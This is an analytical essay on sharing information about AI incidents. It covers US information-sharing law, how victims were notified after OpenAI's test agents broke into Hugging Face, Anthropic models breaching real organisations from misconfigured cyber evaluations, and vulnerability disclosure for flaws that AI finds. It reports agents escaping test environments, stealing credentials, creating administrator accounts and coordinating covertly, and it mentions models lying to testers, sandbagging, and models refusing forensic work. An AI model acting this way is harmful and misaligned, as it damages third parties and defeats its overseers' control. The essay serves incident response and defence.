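A transcript of a model misbehaving without an attacker is the hardest to classify. The Act's definition of a threat refers to an action and does not mention a human attacker, so the records of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face would probably qualify. If an agent gets out of its own test environment, the transcript may reveal a vulnerability in the developer's controls, which would also qualify. But if a model lies to its testers or deliberately does poor work, it usually threatens no information system, so the transcript almost certainly falls outside the Act. Even in the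 Hugging Face case, the Act covers only what is necessary to describe the threat, which may not include the agents' reasoning beforehand, the part safety researchers might most want to see.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said there was a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what is needed for AI. He still wanted Congress to update them, for example to include distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a rival model's outputs.

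### The protections and their limits

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows a company to share qualifying information with any other company or with the federal government, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The sender must first remove personal information that it knows identifies someone and that is not directly related to the threat. Recipients must obey any lawful restrictions the sender sets, which may give a TLP label legal force that it lacks on its own.

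The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving such information in line with the Act. To be protected, information sent to the federal government generally has to go through a Department of Homeland Security process, with exceptions for follow-up conversations and for a company's dealings with its own regulator. A developer that emails an indicator straight to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, may have permission to share it but no protection from lawsuits.

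Competitors that exchange indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes do not break antitrust law. Under the U.S. Code, federal, state and local agencies must withhold the information from public-records requests. Governments may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement, but they may draw on it when writing cybersecurity rules.

Federal officials are also allowed to use the information they receive to respond to a specific threat from a weapon of mass destruction, but a company that reports a jailbreak that could help someone make such a weapon may get no protection.

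Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the Act does not override contracts such as confidentiality agreements and terms of service, so it would not have freed JPMorganChase to warn other banks. The Act also does not change any other law that requires a company to give information to the government.

### A law on short extensions

Congress let the Act lapse on 30 September 2025. A funding law revived it on 12 November, but only through 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It then lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed an extension on 3 February that ran through 30 September 2026. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes this extension as retroactive to the original expiry date. A stopgap bill later moved the expiry date to 11 December,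 according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

Most of Congress does not appear to object to the Act itself, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants it to come with a ban on the government pressuring social media companies over what their users post, and he objects to the CISA agency's past work in that area. On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Only the House version of the bill included one. On 8 December, three days before the deadline, the House introduced a spending bill with another short extension (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House*).

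Information that a company shared before a lapse keeps its protection, but sharing during a lapse is riskier. Although the February law covered the gap retroactively, a lawyer advising a client in October 2025 could not have counted on that. Companies that expect to share regularly should keep dated records of what they sent and write agreements that would still work without the Act.

### Competitors, customers and lawyers

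When the Act has lapsed or does not cover the information, ordinary law applies. Antitrust law is a concern because the companies that most need to hear about a jailbreak are often competitors. Sharing a technical warning is very different from fixing prices, but the conversation can drift to commercial matters. Even the Act's antitrust exemption excludes boycotts and exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists and plans for future competition, so it is sensible to keep these out of any call with a rival. If one customer is abusing several companies' models, the companies can compare technical signs of the abuse, but each should decide alone whether to close the account, since a joint refusal to serve someone could look like a boycott.

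Customer privacy is harder to protect in AI incidents because the evidence is often customers' conversations with a model. Mondaq's *CISA 2015 Congress Faces Sept 30 Deadline to Reauthorize Vital Cybersecurity Law* explains that the Act's "notwithstanding" wording removed the threat of lawsuits under US laws on wiretapping and electronic communications. If a customer wrote the biological jailbreak, the developer may not have that protection when it shares the conversation. Its testers can reproduce the flaw in their own words and share that version instead. A developer with users in Europe also has to check European privacy law, which a US statute cannot override.

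Legal privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court, but the company can lose that privilege by showing them to outsiders. The Act prevents this loss when a company gives indicators to the federal government, but not when it gives them to a rival, a victim or a safety organisation such as METR. Investigators can reduce the risk by recording times, addresses and model outputs in one document and the lawyers' views on fault in another, so that the company can share the facts without the legal advice.

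### Group discussions and ANCHOR-CI

Companies also discuss threats with officials in groups, and people disagree about what protection companies have in those discussions. For nearly two decades, companies used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) for this. DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which would have required open meetings and public records. The Trump administration abolished CIPAC in March 2025.

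On 1 July 2026 DHS replaced it with ANCHOR-CI (Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure). ANCHOR-CI has councils for sectors, industries, regions and cross-sector problems. CISA approves the members, and the arrangement runs for two years at a time. A former CISA official suggested in CyberScoop that one council might deal with threats from AI (*ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*).

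Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* criticises ANCHOR-CI for lacking the liability protections that companies valued most in CIPAC. Smart Cities Dive also reports that these protections are missing. But the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, concludes in *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections.

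Part of the disagreement seems to be about what CIPAC protected. The former CISA official traces its legal basis to its exemption from the advisory-committee law, which ANCHOR-CI also has. That exemption lets councils meet in private but, contrary to a common belief, does not protect their records from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. In CyberScoop's *Sources*, a former DHS official instead described CIPAC as a liability shield for conversations among many parties, and said that the 2015 Act covers only one-to-one conversations between a company and the government. The Act's wording does not support that claim, since it lets companies share with "any" other non-federal body and applies its antitrust exemption to "2 or more private entities".

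Companies may therefore have lost less legal protection than they think, but AI developers still face a gap. If an executive tells an ANCHOR-CI council that a model's biological safeguards have failed, the meeting may be private, but the statement is probably not a cyber threat indicator, in which case the 2015 Act would offer no defence against a lawsuit over it.

### Legal fear and the risks of immunity

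Before the 2015 Act, companies' chief lawyers hesitated to share threat information because they feared lawsuits and regulators, according to Baker McKenzie's *CISA Liability Protections Terminate*. Law firms and trade groups often make this argument, and they have an interest in legal protection for companies. But FDD (2026) reported that after CIPAC closed, oil and gas leaders withheld a cyber working group's findings from the government and cancelled a spring meeting because they no longer knew what they could safely share.

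Daniel, by contrast, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much without a long-term renewal of the Act, though the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. The two accounts are compatible, because established partners have contracts and habits to rely on, while a newcomer's lawyers may prefer to wait. Many AI developers and safety organisations are new to this kind of exchange, so legal uncertainty could hold them back more than it does a long-standing ISAC.

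The case against broad immunity is that a company has less reason to be careful if nobody can sue it. One version of the bill, published by the U.S. Congress, would have allowed lawsuits against companies for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The liability section that became law has no such exception. The Act also creates no duty to warn anyone or to act on a warning. According to Lawfare, Congress gave the Act an end date because of concerns about the powers it contains.

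The immunity covers monitoring for threats and sharing or receiving information about them, but not the conduct that caused an incident. If OpenAI gave Hugging Face its agents' logs under the Act, nobody could sue OpenAI for handing them over, but Hugging Face could still sue over the break-in. A company that knowingly left unrelated personal information in the logs would not have followed the Act, so it could lose the immunity.

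That makes a limited extension to AI reasonable. Congress could protect the sharing of dangerous jailbreaks and transcripts, restore the exception for gross negligence, and leave developers liable for what their models do. Wider immunity would be harder to justify, especially if a developer could keep evidence of a dangerous model out of an enforcement case by volunteering it first. Daniel has urged Congress to renew the current Act for a medium term while it works on new definitions.

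## Telling the affected company and investigating together

Hugging Face had been investigating the July 2026 intrusion for about a week when it learned that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI had records of what the agents had done, but nobody there had connected them with Hugging Face. The companies found the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

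### Who knew what, and when

The chronology below combines OpenAI's technical report of 26 August with Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July.

| July 2026 (UTC) | Event | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 16:07 | OpenAI's agents run their first confirmed command on a Hugging Face server | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends; Hugging Face detects it early that week | An AI agent has broken in | Nothing yet |
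| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Not which model was responsible, or whose | Hugging Face has had an incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the incident affected its data | A customer is worried | No more than the day before |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems | No more than before | Its agents are misbehaving inside its own network |
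| 20 July | The two companies compare what they have found | The agents were probably OpenAI's | Its agents probably broke into Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | | |

The agents were taking a test of hacking skills. On 16 July Hugging Face was considering two incorrect explanations, that someone had jailbroken a model hosted by a provider or that someone was running an open-weight model without restrictions. It had also noticed that the agents seemed to be using software built for security research, which in hindsight was a good clue.

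OpenAI dates its customer enquiry to 17 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on a video of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. Time zones could explain the difference, since an evening in San Francisco is already the next day in UTC. On either date, the two companies were in touch at least three days before they realised they had the same problem.

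### How the investigations joined

The agents had stored files in an outside account on a service that OpenAI identifies only as Organization 1. OpenAI's responders kept copies of the files when they removed the originals from public view. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in the copies and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own intruder. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname, or network name, of an OpenAI server.

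Each clue was weaker alone, because two thieves can steal the same credential and a server used in an attack may belong to another victim. But two unrelated intruders would be very unlikely to share the credentials, the server and the storage account. OpenAI treated the credentials as evidence of a possible link and the other two clues as strengthening it.

The match depended on OpenAI's decision to preserve the files. If the responders had deleted them, they might have protected Hugging Face's credentials from strangers without learning whose credentials they were.

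OpenAI said in its announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover what the agents had done on OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's reply to link the agents to the intrusion.

### Two separate delays

Detection took seven days and twenty hours, from the agents' first command on a Hugging Face server to OpenAI's alert. Notification took about a day more, from the alert to the match with Hugging Face.

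OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the intrusion while it was under way. The alert that eventually came was about OpenAI's own research systems, which the agents were also attacking. It is hard to say when OpenAI would have started investigating if the agents had left those systems alone after 13 July. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert.

Taking a day to notify Hugging Face looks more reasonable. Nothing in the alert showed a connection to another company, so the responders had to work out what the agents had been doing and search the files the agents had left behind. They contacted Hugging Face the same day they found its credentials.

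The delay in detection looks longer if it is measured from earlier warning signs. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that agents had taken over Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July intrusion. Still, if OpenAI had called Hugging Face in May, Hugging Face would have had a contact at OpenAI and a reason to call them in July.

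Notifying Hugging Face faster after the alert could have saved it a day at most, and the agents had left its systems almost a week earlier. OpenAI would have had to detect the agents sooner to limit the damage. The late notice was still useful because Hugging Face had been using its own logs to reconstruct what OpenAI could see from the agents' side.

### Whether sharing indicators would have helped

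Exchanging indicators of compromise would probably have linked the two cases sooner. Hugging Face had extracted indicators from its logs by 16 July but did not include any in its public disclosure. If it had sent OpenAI the hostname in reply to the enquiry of 17 July, someone at OpenAI might have recognised the server as the company's own. That would have saved three days and might have let OpenAI stop the agents before 19 July, when they took over more of OpenAI's infrastructure.

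This assumes that Hugging Face had found the hostname by 17 July, but OpenAI's report gives no date for the discovery. It also assumes that the enquiry reached the investigators. A customer's question about its data may well go to a support team, which would have had no reason to send back technical evidence.

Hugging Face also had reasons to be careful about publishing indicators, which could have alerted the intruder and embarrassed an innocent company whose server the intruder had used.

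A private message to the owner of each outside system in the logs would have avoided most of those risks. It could have been as short as "your server appears in our investigation, at these times; please check it". Even an owner who isn't a suspect needs the warning, because their machine may have been hijacked. Hugging Face could have sent a similar message to Organization 1, which could then have looked into the account.

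OpenAI could also have found the link on its own. When companies learn of an intrusion, they usually check whether they were affected, as OpenAI did on 17 July when it asked about its own data. A company that runs autonomous agents also has to consider whether it might be the source. OpenAI knew that it was running hacking tests, and the disclosure described an AI agent that seemed to be using security-research software. OpenAI might have confirmed the link that day by searching the research network's outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face.

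Exchanging indicators faster would have helped OpenAI, the other services the agents were using and anyone the agents might have attacked next. It would not have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face, because the company had no indicators to send until it had found the intruder.

### Working together after the match

The two companies' first public accounts differed. Hugging Face described an intrusion that began with a malicious dataset, while OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. The Record called the two attack paths materially different and noted that OpenAI had not said which data its agents reached or how long they had access. The later reports showed that the agents had used all of these methods, and each company had first described the part it could see most clearly.

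On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail about the hack. OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete but gave no date. The next day Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote on X that he had met OpenAI's executives and asked for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study, and he asked for $100 million in computing resources to build cyber defences.

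OpenAI met the first request in stages. It contributed to the technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July, and the next day it added seven bullet points to its own announcement. Readers needed both documents because each included details missing from the other. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, pointed out that OpenAI's update named the JFrog product its agents had exploited to reach the internet, which Hugging Face's timeline had not. Hugging Face's timeline identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the commercial models that had refused much of the company's forensic work. OpenAI gave its Black Hat talk on 5 August and published its full report three weeks later. Its July updates did not mention the $100 million.

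#### Notices to other services

The agents had also used other companies' services. In its 28 July update, OpenAI reported four accounts on four services in the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other tests. The agents had used one of the four to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI did not name the services, but said it would keep notifying their owners directly.

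Telling the service is sensible because it can check whether the same intruder used other accounts, but the account's owner also needs to know. In the case of Modal Labs, which runs other companies' software on its machines, the agents broke into an application that a customer had left open to the internet and launched attacks on Hugging Face from there. The customer had to fix the application. Modal's own platform was unharmed, but the company still had to reassure everyone else.

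#### Public corrections

Hugging Face's timeline did not make that distinction clear enough at first. On 29 July, two days after publishing it, the company added that Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way". Forlini called this a quiet update. Modal could probably have prevented the problem if it had seen the relevant paragraph before publication.

OpenAI also had to clarify its announcement, which had described the more capable of the models involved as "pre-release" and so suggested that it would be released to the public. A week later, OpenAI corrected that impression and said it had deactivated the model. The next day, responders found and shut down another version from the same model family.

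Errors like these are hard to avoid when companies publish early, and the public was better off with an incomplete statement on 21 July than with silence until late August. OpenAI dated its updates so that readers could see what had changed. Sending the correction to everyone who received the original also helps, because a security team that has already acted on the error may never look at the page again.

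### How Anthropic notified the organisations its models reached

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. On Thursday 23 July, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that by Friday the company had found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were supposed to be working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

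On Monday 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular, the partner whose test environments were involved, and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

Hugging Face had caught its intruder without help, but the organisations in Anthropic's case might never have found out on their own, so the notice mattered more to them. It also came much later, as the earliest incident dated from April, about three months or more before Anthropic found it. In the most serious incident, the model took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

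Another three days, including a weekend, passed between discovery and notification. Anthropic had already stopped the tests, so its models were not adding to the damage. But the models had got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, which anyone else could have exploited that weekend. A short message on Friday would have been better, even if it had included little beyond which system to check.

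In one incident, Anthropic could not easily identify some of the victims. A model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company, which was among the three organisations. Anthropic also sent the indicators to PyPI's team. Telling an intermediary makes sense in such a case because it may have download records that the developer lacks. If an affected organisation doesn't answer, an intermediary, the organisation's hosting provider or the national cyber agency might also help.

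Anthropic's first count was incomplete. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set of tests that the original search had missed. These tests included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It said it had notified all affected parties.

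The company also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. Victims don't need the first notice to explain the model's motives, and the developer may well have to retract that explanation.

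### What to send in the first notice

These cases suggest that a developer should send the first notice as soon as it has good evidence that a model entered someone else's system or holds someone else's credentials. The developer doesn't have to know why this happened, or whether it caused an incident already in the news. OpenAI sent its message about credentials before it had established that it was responsible, and the reply supplied the missing evidence.

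A developer could aim for the following timetable:

| Time from first evidence | What to send | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| A few hours | The times of the activity in UTC; the accounts, addresses and hostnames involved; which credentials to replace; whether the activity has stopped; a named contact | The cause, the model's name and the question of fault |
| One day | What the model read, copied or changed, as far as anyone knows; other services it used; a fuller list of indicators; the time of the next update | The model's motives |
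| The following days | Relevant parts of the agents' logs; corrections; a draft of any public statement that names the recipient | A complete history of the incident |

The first message should also include a question, such as whether the recipient has seen the same account or already replaced the credentials. It needs a TLP label and a way to check the sender's identity. If the developer already has a contact at the victim company, it can call that person and send the technical details separately.

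Some events don't justify an urgent call, and an ordinary message during working hours would be enough. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, and the police never received it. OpenAI's agents also read public information on websites run by two US agencies, where the company found no sign of a break-in. If the tip had reached detectives, however, the police would have needed a call at once, even though nobody had broken into anything.

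### What to preserve

Responders want to remove an intruder's tools quickly, but those tools may be the best evidence of whom else the intruder attacked. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 file repositories that the agents had used to pass messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. A team should copy the files before taking steps like these, and record the time of each change so that later investigators can distinguish the agents' actions from the clean-up.

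The developer should keep the agents' full transcripts, the network logs, the test settings and the exact version of the model. OpenAI moved the models involved into restricted storage rather than destroying them, so investigators could still study them. The victim should copy its own logs before rebuilding its servers, and the developer can include a reminder in the first notice.

The developer may also discover that it holds the victim's data. It will need some of that data as evidence, but most of its staff have no reason to see it. A sensible arrangement is to seal one copy, record who opens it, and agree with the victim on when to delete it. Any credentials in the data could be misused until the victim replaces them.

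### Who decides, and OpenAI's new plan

Someone has to be able to stop a test and send the first notice without waiting for a meeting. The best candidate is the duty officer for security incidents, because the research team running the test has an interest in finishing it. Executives and lawyers can then decide on the public statement, any report the law requires and compensation. OpenAI's outside experts, including CrowdStrike, were assisting its outside lawyers, a common way to keep findings privileged. This arrangement makes it especially important to keep the facts the victim needs separate from the legal advice.

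OpenAI concluded that its own arrangements had not been clear enough. Its report acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. OpenAI is therefore adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with four parts:

- **Triggers.** A severity scale will determine which behaviours staff must escalate and how they respond. Examples include attempts to get out of a test environment, unauthorised coordination between agents and getting around another company's security controls.
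- **Escalation.** Warnings from automated monitoring and from employees will go through a defined process of assessment.
- **Ownership.** The plan will specify which security, safety and other teams must take part.
- **Decision rights.** It will settle who can pause or end the activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart.

The triggers address the most obvious failure. Under such a scale, the message board that a team saw in late May would presumably have counted as unauthorised coordination and been reported to people who could stop the tests. Making someone responsible for notices is also an improvement. But the plan, as OpenAI has described it, calls for notices only "where appropriate" and sets no deadline. OpenAI was also still developing the severity scale when it published the report in August.

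Anthropic's changes focus on an earlier stage. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human. The company has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use similar monitoring. This should shorten the delay in detection, which was the larger problem in both companies' cases. However, the practices it lists for those organisations do not cover what to tell an outside company after the alert.

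Third parties can also notify the affected organisation, as Transluce did in September. Transluce, which later became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, found signs that AI agents had tried, apparently without success, to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. It told the Canadian government on 28 September, according to ABC News, although it could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. The government said there was no sign of a compromise. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing.

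The attempts took place before OpenAI revised its plan, so they are not a fair test of its new triggers. But Transluce's warning reached Canada almost four months after the first attempt and a month after OpenAI's report. If the agents were OpenAI's, the company had not yet either found the activity in its own records or told the Canadians about it.

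## Reporting a vulnerability to those who can fix it

On 5 July 2026, six days before its agents got into Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken over its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores and distributes software packages. The next day it reported the flaw to JFrog, which could fix it for other users.

Security researchers have a settled procedure for reporting vulnerabilities, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and publishes it once a fix exists or an agreed time has passed. The procedure works best when one maker is responsible for the flaw and has the staff to repair it. AI is now finding many flaws that don't meet these conditions.

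### From first report to publication

The finder starts by checking that the flaw is real. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review every report before it goes out, even when an AI system found the flaw. A good report explains what an attacker could do, which versions have the flaw and how to reproduce it. The finder sends it privately to the vendor's security team, because attackers would also see a post on a public bug tracker.

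The vendor reproduces the flaw, decides how serious it is and writes a patch, which the finder can test against the original attack. The vendor then releases the patch with an advisory on which version customers should install. The finder may wait longer to publish the full technical details. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally sets this delay at 30 days, to give users time to install the patch.

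During this process, the flaw usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier such as CVE-2026-66384, which belongs to one of the Artifactory flaws. The CVE Program authorises software companies and other bodies to assign the numbers, which let customers tell whether two differently worded warnings are about the same flaw. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that an organisation cannot tell from a CVE record which flaw to fix first.

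If the vendor doesn't answer, or if the flaw affects many vendors, the finder can ask a coordinator to take over. The best-known is CERT/CC, part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report, decide whether to accept the case and then contact the vendor. One or two weeks before publication, CERT/CC typically sends the draft notice and the CVE number to the finder and the vendor for comment. CERT/CC makes the final decision on what appears on its own site. The US cyber agency CISA has its own platform for such cases, VINCE-NT, and all reports to CISA must go through it after 17 November 2026.

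Finders and coordinators set quite different deadlines:

| Who sets the deadline | Usual time to publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Industry custom | 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner | Vary by finder |
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch | Earlier if attackers are using the flaw; later if, for example, a technical standard has to change |
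| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; a 14-day extension if the vendor is making progress |
| OpenAI | No fixed time; usually when the vendor agrees | Attackers are using the flaw, or the vendor does not respond |

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is the strictest about publishing on deadline, even without a patch. A firm deadline pressures a vendor that would rather ignore the problem, and it means users eventually learn they are exposed. It also creates a risk that attackers will learn about a flaw nobody has fixed. OpenAI's approach mostly avoids that risk but gives a slow vendor less reason to hurry.

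### The JFrog disclosure

OpenAI's report of 6 July concerned a flaw that had given its agents administrator rights. The news site Axios reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI restricted access to the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and believed it had fixed the problem. Within two days of OpenAI resuming its hacking tests, the agents had used a different unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

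After tracing the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI disclosed the other flaws to JFrog, helped JFrog reproduce them and checked that the patches worked. It could help because it had records of its agents using the flaws. JFrog announced a fix on 27 July. It had already protected its cloud customers and told those who run Artifactory on their own machines to upgrade. Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* reported nine new flaws.

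JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presents the case as a success. In an update on 5 August, JFrog added that OpenAI was running a fully patched system "less than two days after the first security event", and called that turnaround the new bar. But OpenAI was one customer in direct contact with JFrog's engineers. JFrog's public announcement came three weeks after OpenAI's first report. If other customers had to wait that long for the first patch, they waited three times as long as Anthropic's target for a flaw under attack. However, the known attacks were by OpenAI's own agents on OpenAI's own copy of the software, so the danger to others was probably lower than in a criminal campaign.

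JFrog's announcement did not describe the flaws, which gave attackers less information but also made it harder for customers to judge how urgently they needed to upgrade.

The disclosure process largely worked, since JFrog learned of the flaws privately and fixed them. But it could not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI had reported one flaw and then let its agents keep looking for others. When an agent finds and exploits an unknown flaw in a product, the company testing the agent and the vendor should assume there are more. They could search for them together before the tests resume.

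### More flaws than people can repair

JFrog has a paid security team, but much of the software that companies rely on is open source and often written by volunteers. These volunteers may now receive reports from several AI-driven searches at once.

Project Glasswing shows the scale of the problem. In its first month, Anthropic's roughly 50 partners used the Mythos model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) concluded that finding flaws had become much easier and that people could not check, report and patch them fast enough. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

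| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it, but a patch only protects users once they install it. Nearly two thirds of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms.

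Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were presumably already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. Anthropic is therefore accumulating a long private list of unfixed flaws, which would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, so the average presumably leaves out the ones that take longest. Organisations with paid staff can patch flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code.

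#### What the reports cost maintainers

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations. Some of the first AI-generated reports he received were invented, citing functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that the next wave was better but still very large. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Curl's maintainers can usually fix a flaw quickly once they confirm it, but the reports rarely include a fix. Many are duplicates because several people run the same tools.

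The strain extends beyond curl. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey.

Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued against alarm in a CVE forum talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". He pointed out that only a small fraction of published flaws ever need urgent action, and that the catalogue is growing partly because reporting has improved. That is a good reason for companies not to panic over the number of CVEs, but it is less reassuring for maintainers, who have to read a report before they can tell that it isn't urgent.

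Finders can do more of that work themselves. GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* programme, the security company Trail of Bits uses AI to remove duplicates and likely false alarms before its engineers confirm the rest. Finders can also send a patch. Chris Nims of Capital One told the CVE forum that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, though people still reviewed them. Ken Williams of Broadcom warned that AI can find a real flaw and still recommend a weak fix.

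#### Shorter deadlines for overloaded people

Attackers also have AI, which is an argument for publishing vulnerabilities sooner. Anil Madhavapeddy has argued that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so keeping the details private protects less than it used to (summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026)). The code change that fixes a flaw can be one of those clues.

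Anthropic's new policy cuts its usual deadline from 90 days to 30 or 45. The company also promises to agree a pace with any project before sending it a large batch of reports, and to include a candidate patch where it can. The deadline seems reasonable when a tested patch comes with the report. If a volunteer gets only a description, the flaw could be published after 30 days, before anyone has had time to fix it.

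Deadlines also work only if the finder keeps to them. In June, VulnCheck, a security company, counted ten findings that Anthropic had left unpublished past its own 90-day deadline. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has since published many more findings. For each one it cannot yet publish, it lists a hash, a code computed from the finding's details. Outsiders can't work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, they can recompute the hash and check that the details haven't changed.

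### When the flaw is in the model

A flaw in an AI model complicates nearly every step of this procedure, starting with reproduction. A model's output is usually partly random, so a jailbreak may work once and fail on the next attempt. A useful report therefore has to include how many times the finder tried the jailbreak and how often it worked.

The developer also needs to know what the finder was using. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told the researchers that they needed the model's version, the product through which the finder had reached it, and the finder's location, which can affect which law applies. Most of the reporting forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

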